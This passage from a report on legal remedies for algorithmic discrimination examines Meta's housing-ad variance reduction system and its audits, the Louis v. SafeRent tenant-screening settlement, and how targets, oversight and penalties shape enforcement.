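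Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but it worked from totals that Meta had supplied for each advert. It had no data on individual users, so it tested the method on an artificial data set. The results of that test were sensitive to the minimum BISG probability required to assign someone to a racial group. Guidehouse considered Meta's threshold of 50% reasonable.

### What the targets missed

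Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying 36 pairs of adverts, with the system applied to one advert in each pair. They switched it on by labelling adverts for things like golf and hair products as housing adverts. Without the system, the racial variance was above 10% in all 18 tests of race. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. However, they had to estimate the eligible audience from the adjusted adverts, so those adverts may look closer to the target than they were.

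Despite the improvement, adverts with the system on average reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six tests of the hair-product advert, both of the compared groups saw less of it. These losses were avoidable, because the researchers' own method, which splits an advertiser's budget between groups, reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost less.

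The targets also left loopholes. They count displays instead of people, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They also give every advert equal weight. Meta could leave 19% of the larger adverts outside the 10% limit for race, and if it chose the biggest, those could account for most of the displays. Imana and colleagues estimated the share at 79%, using political adverts as a stand-in, but had no evidence that Meta had chosen adverts this way.

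In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta said it would extend the system to job and credit adverts in the United States, although the settlement did not require it. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advert as housing, about 43% to 44% of its displays went to Black users. The share was 55% to 60% when they labelled it as a job or credit advert, and 60% to 65% without the system. They tested only one advert this way, three times for each label, but the results suggest that the system made much less difference where Meta had no binding target.

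Oversight of Meta's system was set to end on 27 June 2026. The government opened its complaint in August 2018, took more than four years to get the system running, and then supervised it for about three and a half. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, as updated in May 2026, still stops advertisers from targeting housing adverts by sex or postcode. But those rules limit what advertisers can choose, while the system existed to correct what Meta's algorithm does after they have chosen.

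### Louis v. SafeRent

SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score for each rental applicant, based on information such as credit history and debts unrelated to rent. Mary Louis and other applicants in Massachusetts alleged that SafeRent gave unfairly low scores to Black and Hispanic applicants and to people who pay part of their rent with government vouchers. Their law firm, Cohen Milstein, says that SafeRent left vouchers out of the score, although public housing authorities pay more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent on average.

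The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2024) approved a settlement in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* on 20 November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, with up to $1.175 million going to rejected voucher holders and the rest to legal fees and administration, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on the case. Fortune (2024) reports that the company admitted no fault and maintained that its scores were lawful.

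For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers, or a recommendation based on one. Cohen Milstein says this applies nationwide. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that landlords who want a score must certify that the applicant does not have a voucher. Cohen Milstein also says that if SafeRent develops another score to use after the five years, an independent organisation acceptable to the claimants must validate it.

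The settlement restricts whom SafeRent may score without changing how the score works. A Black applicant without a voucher still gets a score based on credit history, so any racial proxy in it remains. A landlord who reads a voucher holder's full record may also give credit history as much weight as the algorithm did. The claimants complained that the model did not take vouchers into account, so one alternative would have been to add them as a feature. But the settlement's limit is much easier to check, because anyone who sees a report can tell whether it contains a score.

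### Why orders go out of date

If a court orders the hypothetical employer to stop counting career gaps, the vendor's next update may rely on seniority instead, or the employer may buy a different model that the order doesn't cover. Similarly, the SafeRent settlement does not stop landlords from buying scores for voucher holders from another company. Proxies can also change with the applicants. If more men take time off to look after children, career gaps will become a weaker proxy for sex, and some other feature may become a stronger one.

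A performance target works better under these changes because it doesn't depend on which features the model uses. If an update to Meta's algorithm had introduced a new proxy, the variance could have risen in the next four-monthly report. The target also reflected changes in the audience, because Meta recalculated the baseline from the previous 30 days.

Targets also have weaknesses. The defendant will work towards whatever the target measures, as the loopholes in Meta's targets show, and small employers have too few applicants for reliable measurement. For large employers, a court could set a target that applies to any model they use while the order lasts, and require a test before each major update.

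A target also needs consequences for missing it. Under the Meta settlement, if the company missed a target, it had to explain why and how it would correct the problem. The parties could start a formal dispute over the targets only after two consecutive misses, a period of eight months, and that dispute might eventually reach a judge.

### Who can check

Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, but the government had to agree to the choice. The reviewer could ask for more information, and the dispute could go to court if Meta refused. Imana and colleagues argue that reviewers should also run test adverts, because checking a company's calculations cannot show whether its data are right. Upturn's *Minimum Standards and an Evaluation of Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025) adapts their analysis for advocates and enforcement agencies.

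For a private hiring model, a court would have to give a regulator or an independent expert access to the model and to applicants' results, and order the employer to keep old versions of the model. Regulators can also insist on reports as part of a settlement, as Massachusetts did with Earnest. Publishing reports helps only if it continues. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the Meta case, last updated in January 2025, lists no reviewer's report on the last year and a half of the settlement.

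### Whether the sums deter anyone

An employer may compare the cost of fixing its model with the cost of losing in court. The hypothetical employer would make 15 fewer successful hires if it switched to the less discriminatory model. Few rejected applicants will sue, because most never learn that a model put them at a disadvantage. The employer has no financial reason to switch unless the likely awards exceed the cost of 15 unsuccessful hires.

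The penalties so far have been small for large companies. Meta's penalty of $115,054 was the most the law allowed, but it equalled about 30 seconds of the company's 2022 revenue. Deliveroo's was €50,000. Facebook had faced complaints about discriminatory advertising since 2016 (Reuters, 2022), and the 2019 settlement did not prevent the 2022 lawsuit, although the later case also dealt with how Meta's own algorithm delivered adverts.

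Collective claims can make damages a stronger deterrent. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claims against Workday, so even $1,000 each would come to over $15 million. A vendor may also fear losing a product more than paying damages. SafeRent lost the right for five years to sell scores for voucher holders, which may have cost it more than the settlement payment. From December 2027, companies that breach the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

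European law also limits a defendant's ability to end a discrimination claim by paying. In *Asociația Accept* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a purely symbolic sanction is not enough. In *Braathens* (2021), an airline offered to pay the compensation a passenger had claimed for ethnic discrimination, but did not admit discriminating. The Court held that the passenger was still entitled to a ruling on whether discrimination had occurred. An applicant who cares more about the model than about compensation can therefore refuse a similar offer and ask for a judgment that later applicants can cite.
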